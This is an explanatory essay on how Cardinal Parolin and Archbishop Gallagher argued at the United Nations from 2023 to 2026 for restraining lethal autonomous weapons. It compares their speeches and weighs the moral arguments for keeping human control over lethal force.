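# Cardinal Parolin and Archbishop Gallagher on Autonomous Weapons at the United Nations

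## Who are Parolin and Gallagher, and in what capacity do they speak at the UN?

Cardinal Pietro Parolin and Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher are the Catholic Church's two senior diplomats. In speeches at the United Nations in New York since 2023, they have asked governments to restrain lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human decision once switched on. In September 2025 Gallagher asked the Security Council for an immediate moratorium on developing or using such weapons, and for a treaty to keep decisions over life and death under human control. He and Parolin base this request on the moral claim that only human beings can judge whether to kill. They speak for the Holy See, the Church's central government, which has no arsenal to bargain with and no vote in the General Assembly. The case is interesting largely because it shows what such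 a government can get from states that have both.

### The Holy See and its seat at the UN

That government is the Holy See, meaning the Pope and the central offices through which he governs the Church. Newspapers usually call it "the Vatican", but Vatican City is a separate legal entity, a territory of less than half a square kilometre that keeps the Pope from living under another state's laws. Vatican City State's *Partecipation in International Organizations* distinguishes the two, listing the Holy See as a member of the International Telecommunication Union "also on behalf of Vatican City State". The Holy See, not Vatican City, exchanges ambassadors with more than 180 countries and has the seat at the UN.

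The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the UN since 6 April 1964, taking part without being a member. The General Assembly set out the terms in resolution 58/314 of July 2004, reproduced in the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*. The Holy See may speak in the general debate, where national leaders give speeches at the start of each Assembly session. It may also speak on any agenda item after the member states have finished, reply to other speakers, and have its papers circulated as official documents. It may not vote or put forward candidates. It may co-sponsor only draft resolutions that mention the Holy See, so it must rely on a sympathetic government to sponsor any other draft on autonomous weapons.

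The restrictions do not apply in some treaty negotiations. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General*, which interprets the resolution, the Holy See has the same rights as member states, including the right to vote, at conferences that the Assembly convenes and opens to "all States". At one such conference in 2017, it voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which Gallagher signed in New York. If the Assembly called a similar conference on autonomous weapons, the Holy See would presumably vote there too.

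Even so, that would be one vote among nearly two hundred. The Holy See has no arms industry and no army beyond a small guard, so it cannot offer to give up a weapon if another state does the same, and it has no trade to withhold. Its influence depends on persuasion. The Tablet's editorial *Priorities of Vatican diplomacy* (2026) points to a near-unanimous consensus among nations that the head of the Catholic Church is "officially worth dealing with". Its diplomats can get a hearing in most capitals, and more than a billion Catholics live under the governments they address. The Holy See's lack of military interests makes it a disinterested adviser, but it also means that the Holy See would bear none of the military disadvantages of the restraint it recommends.

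### Two offices and one chain of command

Parolin has been Secretary of State since 2013, a broader role than the American office of the same name. Phil Lawler, in Catholic Culture's *Is a change looming for the Vatican's second-in-command?*, compares the job to a prime minister's, because the Secretariat of State conducts diplomacy and also coordinates all the other departments of the Roman Curia, the Church's central administration. Gallagher works under him as Secretary for Relations with States and International Organisations (Holy See, 2025), in effect the foreign minister.

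Press reports can confuse the two men, since "top diplomat" can mean either. Peltz (2023), in *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules*, an Associated Press report, uses it for Gallagher, then a few lines later calls him the foreign minister, which is the more useful description. The caption to the photograph above the report wrongly calls him "Secretary of State". The Catholic Register's *Fundamental change needed to protect humanity amid arms race, says Vatican diplomat* (2025) uses "top diplomat to the United Nations" for a third man, Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, who was then the permanent observer in New York. "Permanent observer" refers to both the Holy See's status and the diplomat who heads its mission.

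Gallagher and Parolin have alternated in the general debate. Gallagher spoke in 2023 and 2025, and Parolin in 2024 and 2026. Both speak for the Holy See. Gallagher opened his 2025 speech, which the mission published as *Better Together* (2025), with greetings from Pope Leo XIV, and The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin at the UN* (2026) reports that Parolin conveyed the Pope's greetings a year later. Lawler's October 2026 article discusses speculation that Leo might replace Parolin. Parolin was still in office that November, and Gallagher in early December, when he addressed European ministers, according to Catholic Culture's *Archbishop Gallagher urges nations to rediscover courage to negotiate*.

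Authority runs from the Pope to Parolin, from Parolin to Gallagher, and from Gallagher's section of the Secretariat of State to the missions in New York and Geneva. *Praedicate Evangelium* (2022), Pope Francis's constitution for the Curia, confirms most of this. Under Articles 44 and 45, the Secretariat assists the Pope directly, the Secretary of State directs it, and its Section for Relations with States has its own Secretary. Article 49 makes that section responsible for representing the Holy See in intergovernmental organisations and conferences, and requires any other Vatican department to get the section's approval before publishing a statement on international affairs. Under Article 31, no office may do anything "grave and extraordinary" without first informing the Pope.

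These articles do not name the New York or Geneva missions, but there is good evidence that both answer to the Secretariat of State. Article 52 says that Gallagher's section deals, within its own area, with matters involving papal representatives, and the heads of the two missions are papal representatives. The Vatican's website also lists a speech by the New York observer, Holy See (2004), under "Secretariat of State", the same heading as Gallagher's 2025 speech.

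Monsignor El Kassis was the observer in New York by October 2026, according to Zazoom's *La Santa Sede alle Nazioni Unite* (2026), which summarizes a Vatican News report. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero has been the observer in Geneva since 2023, and GCatholic's directory *Holy See Representation* still listed him in July 2026. According to UN Geneva (2023), he served from 2009 to 2013 as Under-Secretary for Relations with States, a deputy's post in the section that Gallagher now runs.

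The Geneva diplomats work for Parolin and Gallagher, so any difference in wording between the two groups' statements is a difference within one foreign service. It could reflect a real change of policy, but it could as easily reflect the occasion. Balestrero's staff write for arms-control lawyers who will spend days on a single subject, while Parolin has to fit Ukraine, Gaza and much else into one speech. The chain of command also doesn't show who drafts what, and Gallagher may well borrow phrases that someone in Geneva wrote first.

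### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a legal definition of LAWS. The working definition is a weapon that, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. One example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon somewhere between a drone and a missile, built to destroy air-defence radars, which usually have people nearby. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect to find radars. It circles there, and when it detects a radar signal that matches its programming, it dives on the source and explodes. The crew chose the area and the type of target, but nobody chose that particular radar or approved the strike.

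A remotely piloted drone such as the American Reaper works differently, although it looks more like the popular idea of a robot weapon. Its crew watch live video at a ground station that may be thousands of kilometres away, choose the target and release the missile. The aircraft can fly itself for long stretches, but it isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here because a person still decides whether to attack.

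Software that only advises a commander also falls outside the definition. Such a program might sift satellite images and intercepted signals to produce a list of possible targets, which an officer then accepts or rejects. The boundary is hard to draw partly because an officer who approves each suggestion after a few seconds may be deciding very little, even though the decision is formally human. Peltz noted in 2023 that there were open questions about the line between autonomous weapons and the computer-aided systems that armies already had. Some drones also blur this line because the operator picks a target on the screen, but the drone then follows and strikes it on its own, even if the enemy jams the radio link.

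Diplomats often try to avoid the difficulty by asking for "meaningful human control", which means roughly that a person should understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. The phrase shifts the debate from the machine to the person but doesn't specify how much understanding or time the person needs. Gallagher used it in his 2025 statement to the Security Council.

### The forums, and which of them can make a treaty

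Parolin and Gallagher speak mostly at UN meetings where nobody negotiates. One is the general debate, held each September, which UN News' *Resolution expands participation of Holy See in UN* describes as attracting national leaders from across the globe. Speakers read prepared texts on subjects of their choice. The debate gives them a good chance to be heard but produces no decisions. Parolin also spoke at the Summit of the Future on 23 September 2024, as Catholic Review's *Ending poverty, arms race and regulating AI are key priorities* (2024) reported. At that one-time meeting of leaders, governments adopted the Pact for the Future, a political declaration with no legal force.

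The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member state, but it does not draft treaties. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution, and all five have advanced militaries. The Holy See is not one of the Council's fifteen members and speaks when the Council opens a meeting to others. South Korea convened such a debate on artificial intelligence on 25 September 2025. The Holy See Mission (2025) published a text for that day without naming the speaker, but a newsletter from the mission (2025) attributes it to Gallagher.

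The First Committee handles disarmament for the General Assembly. It meets each autumn, after the leaders have gone home, and the New York observer usually represents the Holy See there. The committee begins with its own general debate. Caccia's statement of 17 October 2025, in which the Holy See Mission (2025) urged states to conclude a ban by 2026, appears to belong to that debate, although The Catholic Register placed it in the Assembly's general debate. The committee drafts resolutions, and the full Assembly votes on them. These resolutions do not bind states to disarm, but the Assembly can pass one that convenes a conference to negotiate a treaty, as it did for the 2017 nuclear ban. It can also adopt a finished treaty text by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013.

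The specialised talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or limits particular kinds of weapon. States add to the treaty through protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans lasers designed to blind people. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which consists of state delegations despite its name, does the detailed work. The Holy See's mission takes part and submitted a position paper in November 2026, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

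A treaty could therefore come from Geneva, as a new CCW protocol, or from a process that the General Assembly starts. The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a protocol, but any protocol that the CCW adopted would have the agreement of the major military powers taking part. The Assembly can proceed by majority, but the states with the most advanced weapons might then decline to join the treaty, as every nuclear-armed state has declined to join the nuclear ban.

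The Holy See has a stronger standing in Geneva than in New York. It joined the CCW in 1997 and takes part in its meetings as a full party, even though the diplomat who leads its delegation has the title of permanent observer. Under the consensus rule, it could in principle block a decision like any other party. That power is very useful to governments that oppose a treaty, but of little use to the Holy See because it is asking for one.

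## What did they say about autonomous weapons from 2023 to 2026?

On 26 September 2023, towards the end of that year's general debate, Gallagher urged governments to begin talks at once on a legally binding agreement to govern lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). He also called for "a moratorium on them pending the conclusion of negotiations", according to CathNews (2023), a Catholic news site in New Zealand.

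### 2023: a moratorium for as long as the talks last

A moratorium of this kind would give a government that is developing autonomous weapons a reason to want the talks to finish quickly. Without one, the government loses nothing when talks drag on, because it can keep building the weapons in the meantime. This mattered because by 2023 states had been discussing LAWS under the CCW for nine years without producing a treaty.

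The moratorium would be hard to achieve because the governments with the most to lose would have to accept it voluntarily. They might also fear that it would never end, since Gallagher gave no end date and the CCW's consensus rule would let a single state prolong the halt by refusing to agree to a treaty.

Gallagher also left the content of the treaty fairly open. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had been more specific. CathNews reported that he wanted to ban systems that operate without human control or oversight and violate international humanitarian law, and that he wanted countries to work towards the ban by 2026. Gallagher's proposal had no deadline and no list of forbidden weapons, but it included the moratorium, which would have constrained governments before any treaty existed.

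Gallagher's standard, as Peltz quoted it, was "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems". Oversight is a looser requirement than control. An officer who watches a screen and can call off an attack is overseeing a weapon, even if the machine chose the target and the officer had only seconds to object. Gallagher may not have intended the distinction, since diplomats often use the two words interchangeably, but a government that wanted to keep its autonomous weapons would find "oversight" easier to accept.

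Gallagher also supported the creation of an international organisation for AI. Peltz described its purpose as helping countries to exchange science and technology for peaceful uses, and to promote the common good and "integral human development", a Catholic term for development that serves the whole person, not only the economy. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly helps countries to use nuclear technology in medicine and power generation, but it also inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Peltz mentioned no role for the AI organisation in inspecting weapons, so it would not obviously have helped to enforce the treaty that Gallagher wanted.

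Gallagher's remarks on AI went beyond weapons. He warned of "discriminatory use" of the technology against the most fragile and excluded, Tulloch reported in *Archbishop Gallagher to UN*, for Vatican News. He also cited Pope Francis's objection to letting an algorithm decide someone's life and future, which Francis had made earlier that year about asylum claims. CathNews counted Gallagher's remarks on AI among the most extensive by any speaker at that Assembly. In a separate speech on nuclear weapons the same day, he said the risk of nuclear war was at its highest in generations. In the passages that Tulloch quoted, Gallagher treated nuclear weapons and AI as separate problems.

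Pope Francis had already warned the General Assembly, in a 2020 video message, that autonomous weapons would detach warfare further from human agency. Parolin gave the Holy See's speech in the next two general debates. In 2021 he said that every generation must secure peace and human rights afresh, according to Exaudi, a Catholic news agency. In 2022 he called for a peace born of dialogue and not of weapons or fear, according to Global Issues' *Say ‘yes to a world united among peoples,’ urges Holy See* (2022). Gallagher's 2023 speech seems to be the first in which either man made a definite demand about autonomous weapons at the UN, though one of them may have mentioned the weapons in passing before then.

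### 2024: AI and disarmament as separate subjects

Parolin spoke twice for the Holy See within a week in September 2024. At the Summit of the Future on 23 September, he said the meeting should be "a source and a reason for hope", according to The Good Newsroom's *Statement by H.E. Cardinal Pietro Parolin* (2024). Catholic Review reported that he highlighted poverty, nuclear disarmament and the regulation of AI, among other issues.

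It is unclear whether Parolin raised autonomous weapons. The list includes AI regulation and nuclear disarmament, but a speaker can ask for both without mentioning weapons that choose their own targets. AI regulation also covers civilian uses such as hiring software and medical tools, and nuclear warheads work without AI.

The Pact for the Future, adopted the day before he spoke, gave him an opening. In it, governments promised to press ahead with the Geneva talks on LAWS and to develop an "instrument", without prejudging its nature. Gallagher had asked for much more in 2023. The Pact contained no moratorium, and the instrument could turn out to be a non-binding political declaration.

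Parolin then spoke in the general debate on 28 September. Catholic Review's *‘Peace is only possible if it is wanted’* (2024) took its headline from his remarks on peace, which closely resembled the end of Gallagher's speech a year earlier. It is also unclear whether Parolin mentioned AI in weapons there. There is therefore no good evidence that in 2024 he repeated Gallagher's call for a moratorium, and the fact that it was already the Holy See's policy does not show that he did.

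### 2025: two speeches, four days apart

Gallagher's statement to the Security Council on 25 September 2025 was under 500 words long and dealt only with AI (Holy See Mission, 2025).

In 2023 he proposed a moratorium that would last until negotiations ended. In 2025 he called for an "immediate" moratorium on "development or use", but did not say how long it should last. He still wanted a treaty, and he replaced "oversight" with "meaningful human control", a stricter standard and the phrase that supporters of a treaty generally prefer.

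"Development or use" does not cover producing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons, all of which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids for the weapons it covers. A government that read Gallagher's words literally could stop designing new autonomous weapons and promise not to fire its old ones, yet continue to manufacture and export a finished design such as the Harpy. He probably did not intend this, and a speech to the Security Council is not a treaty draft, but a real moratorium would need to cover these activities too.

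It would also need a way to define and check "development". Inspectors can count missiles, but much of what makes a weapon autonomous is software, and an army could develop that software for a drone whose operator still approves every strike. Removing the operator might then require only a small change. Gallagher didn't discuss verification.

Gallagher also addressed other military uses of AI, and warned of a new arms race that extended to space assets and missile defence. He was concerned about miscalculation but did not explain how it might happen. Missile defence is a plausible example. Crews have only minutes, sometimes seconds, to respond to an incoming missile, which gives armed forces a strong reason to automate the response. But automation leaves people less time to discover that an alarm is false. A country that believes its rival has much better missile defences may also fear that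 its own missiles no longer deter attack, and act rashly in a crisis.

Gallagher was more pointed about nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders detect an attack and order a launch. He said that bringing AI into these systems would add unknown risks to nuclear deterrence, a policy he already considered fragile and morally troubling. He made no demand, though he could have asked all the nuclear powers to promise that a human would always decide on a launch, as the American and Chinese presidents had agreed in November 2024.

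Gallagher asked the Council only to "pay close attention to scientific and technological progress" and to recognise that technology which replaces human judgment in matters of life and death crosses "inviolable boundaries that must never be breached". That last phrase implies a permanent prohibition, which is more than a moratorium requires. A moratorium is temporary, and a government could accept one merely to gain time to study the risks. The two are consistent only if the moratorium is meant to last only until a treaty makes the prohibition permanent, which is presumably what he had in mind.

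Four days later, on 29 September, he gave the Holy See's speech in the general debate and did not mention autonomous weapons. The omission is striking because the text, also from the Holy See Mission, is many pages long and has at least three places where the subject would have fitted.

In a long section on disarmament, Gallagher deplored military spending of $2.72 trillion in 2024, expressed concern that some states were withdrawing from disarmament treaties, and called for the full implementation of three nuclear treaties, which he named. In the section on AI, he observed that the technology "learns and makes choices autonomously" and produces results that its programmers did not foresee. He said that it must never replace human moral judgment, and asked for ethical guidelines and regulation. He then discussed the risk that AI poses to jobs.

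The third is a passage on the law of armed conflict, in which Gallagher said that military personnel remain fully responsible for violations and cannot excuse themselves by citing a superior's orders. That principle assumes that a soldier carried out the attack. Gallagher did not ask who would be responsible if a machine had selected the target.

Gallagher had made the demand in the 2023 general debate but left it out in 2025, most likely because he had just dealt with autonomous weapons in the Security Council. Lack of space can't explain the omission, because the 2025 speech included other specific proposals, among them an international ban on surrogate motherhood and a global fund against hunger financed from military budgets. Caccia asked for a ban on autonomous weapons in the First Committee less than three weeks later, so the policy had not changed. Even so, a minister who heard only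 the 2025 general debate would not have learned that the Holy See wanted a moratorium.

### 2026: who answers for a death?

Parolin returned to New York in September 2026. His first speech on AI there was at a high-level meeting on AI and human development. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin addresses UN meetings on AI, Declaration on Right to Development* dates the speech to 23 September, but *Vatican’s top diplomat pushes 2-state solution, ‘limits’ on AI* (Orendain, 2026) dates it to 24 September.

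Parolin granted that technology can spare people repetitive or burdensome work. But he said it was advancing unpredictably, which made its long-term effects on human dignity hard to assess, so it was necessary to "embrace the concept of limits". He also worried that those with more technical and economic resources might impose "their own particular vision of reality" on everyone else, and he wanted the international community to govern the technology.

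Orendain described this as a call for limits on the fast pace of AI development. The passage that Catholic Culture quoted is less definite. In it, Parolin argued that people should accept the idea of limits, even though it may seem contrary to progress. He did not propose a maximum pace there or name a technology that governments should forbid, and the passage doesn't mention weapons. His argument could support a moratorium on LAWS, because a pause makes sense when nobody can yet assess the consequences, but it could equally support slower adoption of AI in schools.

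At another meeting, on the right to development, Parolin said that states facing the greatest structural challenges should have access to technological resources. This recalls Gallagher's wish in 2023 for an international organisation to arrange the exchange of technology, but there is no sign that Parolin revived the idea of such an organisation.

Parolin was more concrete in the general debate on 26 September. He paid particular attention to lethal autonomous weapons and to the danger that an algorithm might obscure who is responsible for a death, according to InfoVaticana's *Parolin defiende ante la ONU la vida* (2026). He said that it must always be possible to establish who designed, authorised and used a system, and who answers for the decisions. Italpress' *Parolin all'Onu, la diplomazia tra pace, multilateralismo e disarmo* (2026) suggested reading the speech as a first outline of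 Pope Leo's international policy.

In practice, this would require an army to record which version of the software was running, who had approved it for service, what area and type of target the crew had entered, and what the sensors detected before the strike. Some governments that oppose a ban could accept much of this, since commanders also want to know why a weapon hit the wrong target.

For the same reason, the demand would not stop anyone from using autonomous weapons. Suppose a Harpy dives on a civilian radar because its signal resembles a military one. Investigators could identify the manufacturer, the officer who authorised the launch and the crew who carried it out, and the law could still hold the officer responsible for sending the weapon there. But none of these people would have chosen that radar, and a record of their roles would not change that.

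Parolin did add a requirement about the decision itself. Quoting the Church document *Magnifica Humanitas*, he said that nobody may delegate the use of lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". He wanted human control that was "effective, conscious and responsible", and he rejected speed and efficiency as the deciding criteria when a life is at stake. The word "conscious" is useful because it excludes an officer who approves a computer's suggestions without considering them. "Opaque" processes could include the same targeting software, which falls outside the definition of LAWS. Parolin's language therefore covers more than Gallagher's did in 2025, although "automated" is so broad that it might also include an ordinary landmine.

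Parolin made these remarks as part of a wider criticism of rearmament. *Cardeal do Vaticano defende desarmamento na ONU e critica corrida armamentista* (Adibuah, 2026) reported that he accepted peoples' right to defend themselves but asked countries not to make self-defence a pretext for massive and nuclear rearmament. Gallagher had said much the same a year earlier, using Pope Francis's words. The resident observer, El-Kassis, gave that September's warning about AI in nuclear systems, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat rues AI integration into nuclear weapons amid rising rhetoric*.

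InfoVaticana's fairly full account of what Parolin said about AI mentions neither a moratorium nor a treaty on autonomous weapons. This is some evidence that he left them out, though the report may have omitted them. If he did leave them out, the Holy See had not abandoned them. In Geneva in November, it again asked for a moratorium and a binding treaty, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

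### The demands compared

In all their known remarks on autonomous weapons, Parolin and Gallagher insisted that a human being remain in charge of lethal force. Their practical requests varied more. Gallagher asked for a moratorium and a treaty in both 2023 and 2025, but he supported an AI organisation only in 2023 and warned about nuclear command only in 2025. Parolin concentrated on responsibility in 2026. In the table, "unclear" means that the published accounts of a speech do not settle the point.

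| Date | Speaker | Forum | Autonomous weapons | Moratorium | Treaty on these weapons | AI organisation | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2023 | Gallagher | General debate | Yes | Yes, until talks conclude | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| 23 September 2024 | Parolin | Summit of the Future | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 28 September 2024 | Parolin | General debate | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
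| 25 September 2025 | Gallagher | Security Council | Yes | Yes, immediate | Yes | No | Yes |
| 29 September 2025 | Gallagher | General debate | No | No | No | No | No |
| 23 or 24 September 2026 | Parolin | Meeting on AI and human development | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 26 September 2026 | Parolin | General debate | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

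## Why do they say a machine must never decide to kill, and does the argument hold?

Parolin and Gallagher had little room at the UN to explain why a machine must never decide to kill, so they relied on conclusions that two popes have argued for elsewhere. The reasoning combines three arguments, which have different weaknesses and support different policies. The argument from judgment is that killing calls for a moral judgment only a person can make. The argument from responsibility is that someone must answer for each death, and automation can hide who that is. The argument from escalation is that autonomous weapons feed an arms race and make war, including accidental war, more likely.

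### The papal texts

Pope Francis set out the first argument in a peace message dated 8 December 2023 (Vatican, 2023). He wrote that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects" and that nobody can reduce the human capacity for moral judgment to a program. He therefore asked for human oversight of weapons. Gallagher had used exactly the same words for this request at the UN ten weeks earlier, so the phrase probably came from the diplomats.

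Francis went further at the G7 summit in June 2024. In *An exciting and fearsome tool* (2024), he distinguished choosing from deciding. A machine makes a "technical choice among several possibilities", using fixed criteria or statistics. Deciding also takes practical wisdom, which he thought only people have. He urged governments to reconsider developing and using autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". He added: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." The following month he repeated these passages to religious leaders in Hiroshima, in *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines* (2024).

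Francis's last sentence is stricter than the distinction before it, in which machines choose and people decide. Under that distinction, a commander could decide to attack and leave the machine to choose among the targets, but Francis ruled out the machine's choice as well.

He also said that human dignity depends on human control, because people would otherwise lose the ability to decide about their own lives. This reasoning fits another of his examples, a prisoner whose release depends on software. It fits war less well, since an enemy soldier also has no say when a human decides whether to shoot him.

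*Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in 2025 with Francis's approval, develops the argument. According to paragraph 100, the weapons are a grave ethical concern because they lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment". The note contains two versions of this claim. In paragraph 32, AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which better software could change. In paragraph 39, only a human being is truly a moral agent, with a conscience and the freedom to accept the consequences of a decision, so better software would not undermine this version.

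Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) released on 25 May 2026. Parolin spoke at its presentation, according to *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ a call for moral wisdom in the age of AI* (Arocho Esteves, 2026). That September he took its demand for conscious human control of lethal force to the UN. Leo also wanted responsibility "clearly defined at every stage", from the designers to the people who rely on a system for concrete decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes these passages. Because they say what humans must do, progress in AI is less likely to undermine them than a claim about what machines can't do.

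### Parolin's own statement

Parolin (2024) gives the fullest version of his view on autonomous weapons in *Artificial Intelligence*, an address to CAPP-USA, the American arm of a foundation that promotes Catholic social teaching. The group's website dates the address only to September 2024, but he almost certainly gave it at CAPP-USA's dinner at the Lotos Club in New York on 27 September, the night before his speech in the general debate. The programme for the *Pro Pontifice Dinner* (2024) lists remarks by Parolin, and his text refers to "this evening".

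Parolin told the diners that machines lack moral judgment yet can perform military functions "with deadly efficiency". He said only humans have "the moral capacity to evaluate the consequences of their actions". He could have put this better, because software may predict consequences well, and might estimate blast damage better than any officer could. The moral question is whether the expected deaths are acceptable.

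He said the Holy See was seeking regulations to prevent "uncontrolled development", but he did not ask for a ban or a moratorium. He also listed the attribution of responsibility among the questions people still had to explore. Two years later, at the UN, he insisted that this question must always have an answer.

### Does killing require a judgment that only a person can make?

Set out in full, the argument from judgment runs:

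1. Nobody may kill a person unless someone has made a moral judgment about killing that person.
2. Only a human being can make a moral judgment.
3. An autonomous weapon selects and kills a person whom no human has considered individually.
4. Therefore nobody may use an autonomous weapon to kill a person.

The popes mostly defend the second premise. The first is at least as controversial.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, would judge a weapon by its conduct. He argues that a robot could obey the law of war better than the average soldier, since it feels no fear or anger and need not shoot first to save itself. His main evidence about soldiers is a US Army survey from the Iraq War. Troops admitted in it to committing war crimes and to seeing others they did not report, in numbers that *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls "staggering". If Arkin is right, a ban could lead to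 more civilian deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says it then becomes ethically problematic to restrict weapons that would kill fewer innocents. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) concludes more modestly that governments should not ban them, "at least not now", and should continue the research.

The survey shows that soldiers often behave badly, but not that a machine would behave better. A weapon would have to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, and recognise someone trying to surrender, in places its designers had not foreseen. The comparison with an unaided, frightened soldier also favours the machine unfairly, because an army could use the same software to warn a soldier or block an unlawful shot, and still require a person to start every attack. That might provide much of the benefit without letting the machine decide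 to kill.

If fully autonomous weapons did kill fewer civilians, a ban could still be right on the view Francis expressed at the G7, that an ethical decision considers "not only an action's outcomes but also the values at stake". But the ban's supporters would have to accept some additional civilian deaths. Parolin's rejection of speed and efficiency as deciding criteria doesn't resolve this difficulty, because the weapons' advantage would be saving lives.

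Most objections to autonomous weapons are contingent, meaning that they depend on the machines' present shortcomings, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains. Some philosophers have looked for an objection that would hold however much the machines improved. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offered two in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). One is that moral judgment does not follow a list of rules, so a machine working from rules will sometimes go wrong. This objection is stronger against machines with hand-written rules than against those that learn from examples.

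The other is that even a machine that always judged correctly could not act for moral reasons. They compared it to a sociopathic soldier who attacks only lawful targets but doesn't care about the people he kills or spares. Most people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such men, even if their conduct was faultless. Purves and his co-authors thought this was a strong reason against using autonomous weapons, but they did not conclude that governments must ban them outright. They held that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh it, while Francis allowed no such exception.

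Another possible reply is that the weapon doesn't need reasons at all. A bullet has none, and nobody objects to it on that ground, because the person who fires it has reasons. Perhaps a commander's reasons are enough for an autonomous weapon too. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply to Purves and his co-authors, also challenges their claim that the objection holds in principle.

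The comparison with a bullet works when the commander has chosen the target. It becomes less convincing as the commander leaves more to the machine. A commander who orders an attack on "any fighter in this valley" has a reason to attack fighters, but no reason to think that the particular man the machine selects is one.

Individual judgment is already hard to exercise in long-range war. An artillery crew shelling a trench ten miles away doesn't consider each soldier in it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine should differ morally from being killed by a human combatant. One possible answer draws on Francis's complaint, in the 2023 peace message, about identifying a unique person with "a set of data". He was discussing software that ranks citizens,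 but a weapon that matches people to a profile does something similar. So does a soldier who fires at a uniform, though the soldier can notice something the profile omits and hold fire.

### Can a commander answer for what the weapon does?

The argument from responsibility is that someone must be able to answer for every death in war, but it may be impossible to establish who that is when a machine selects the target. The conclusion is that armies must keep responsibility traceable or not use the machine.

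Robert Sparrow's article "Killer Robots" (2007) made a stronger version of the argument. The programmers may have warned that the weapon was unpredictable, the commander did not control its particular choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises Sparrow's conclusion that if no human can justly be held responsible for the killing, using the weapon breaches a basic requirement of morality in war. Philosophers call this absence of a responsible person a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

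The obvious reply is that a commander who sends an unpredictable weapon accepts the risk and should answer for the result. The Vatican's own note, *Antiqua et nova*, supports this reply. Paragraph 46 holds people who use AI and follow its results "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". Sparrow feared that nobody could be held responsible, whereas *Antiqua et nova* assumes that there is always somebody responsible, though complex software makes that person hard to identify. Parolin's demand in 2026 to know who designed, authorised and used a system fits the note's view better than Sparrow's.

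Courts may still find it hard to convict anyone. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers commanders who knew or should have known about their forces' crimes and failed to act. It assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, but a machine cannot form criminal intent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) also raises the problem that a commander authorises the weapon at one time and it attacks at another, perhaps too quickly for anyone to be warned first. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would hold the state responsible instead of an individual.

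Despite these difficulties, an officer who knowingly sends a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from fighters is still to blame. The difficulties matter when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still killed the wrong person. But a careful human soldier can also kill the wrong person through an honest mistake for which nobody deserves punishment, so Sparrow's argument is weaker as a case for a complete ban.

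Automation does give people a new excuse. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) discusses "agency laundering", in which someone distances himself from a morally suspect act by blaming the algorithm. This is possible even with targeting software that only advises an officer. The governments that are parties to the CCW affirmed that people must keep responsibility because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). They disagree about how much control that principle requires.

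### Do these weapons make war more likely?

The argument from escalation is that autonomous weapons let a government fight with fewer of its own soldiers at risk, which makes war easier to start. Rivals then build them to avoid falling behind, and machines reacting to each other leave less time to correct an error, so governments should restrain these weapons. This argument does not depend on a theory of moral judgment. Paragraph 99 of *Antiqua et nova* contains most of it, including the objection that such weapons weaken the principle of war as a last resort. Gallagher added the warning about miscalculation in 2025.

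There isn't much evidence for these predictions yet. The same reasoning would count against armour and cruise missiles, which protect the side that uses them. Sparing one's own soldiers is normally a moral advantage, especially for a country defending itself against a larger army. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the greater likelihood of war among the main objections to autonomous weapons, but leaves open whether they would make wars worse or less bad.

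If one country gives up autonomous weapons, a less scrupulous rival might also gain an advantage. This is a good objection to giving them up alone, but not to a treaty that binds both sides. The argument is therefore only as strong as the chances of getting the main military powers to join and of detecting cheating.

### What would count as human control?

Much of the disagreement concerns "meaningful human control", the standard Gallagher used in 2025. The phrase connects judgment to responsibility, since it is unfair to blame people for events they could not influence. But *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes it as more a philosophy of control than a theory specific enough to apply.

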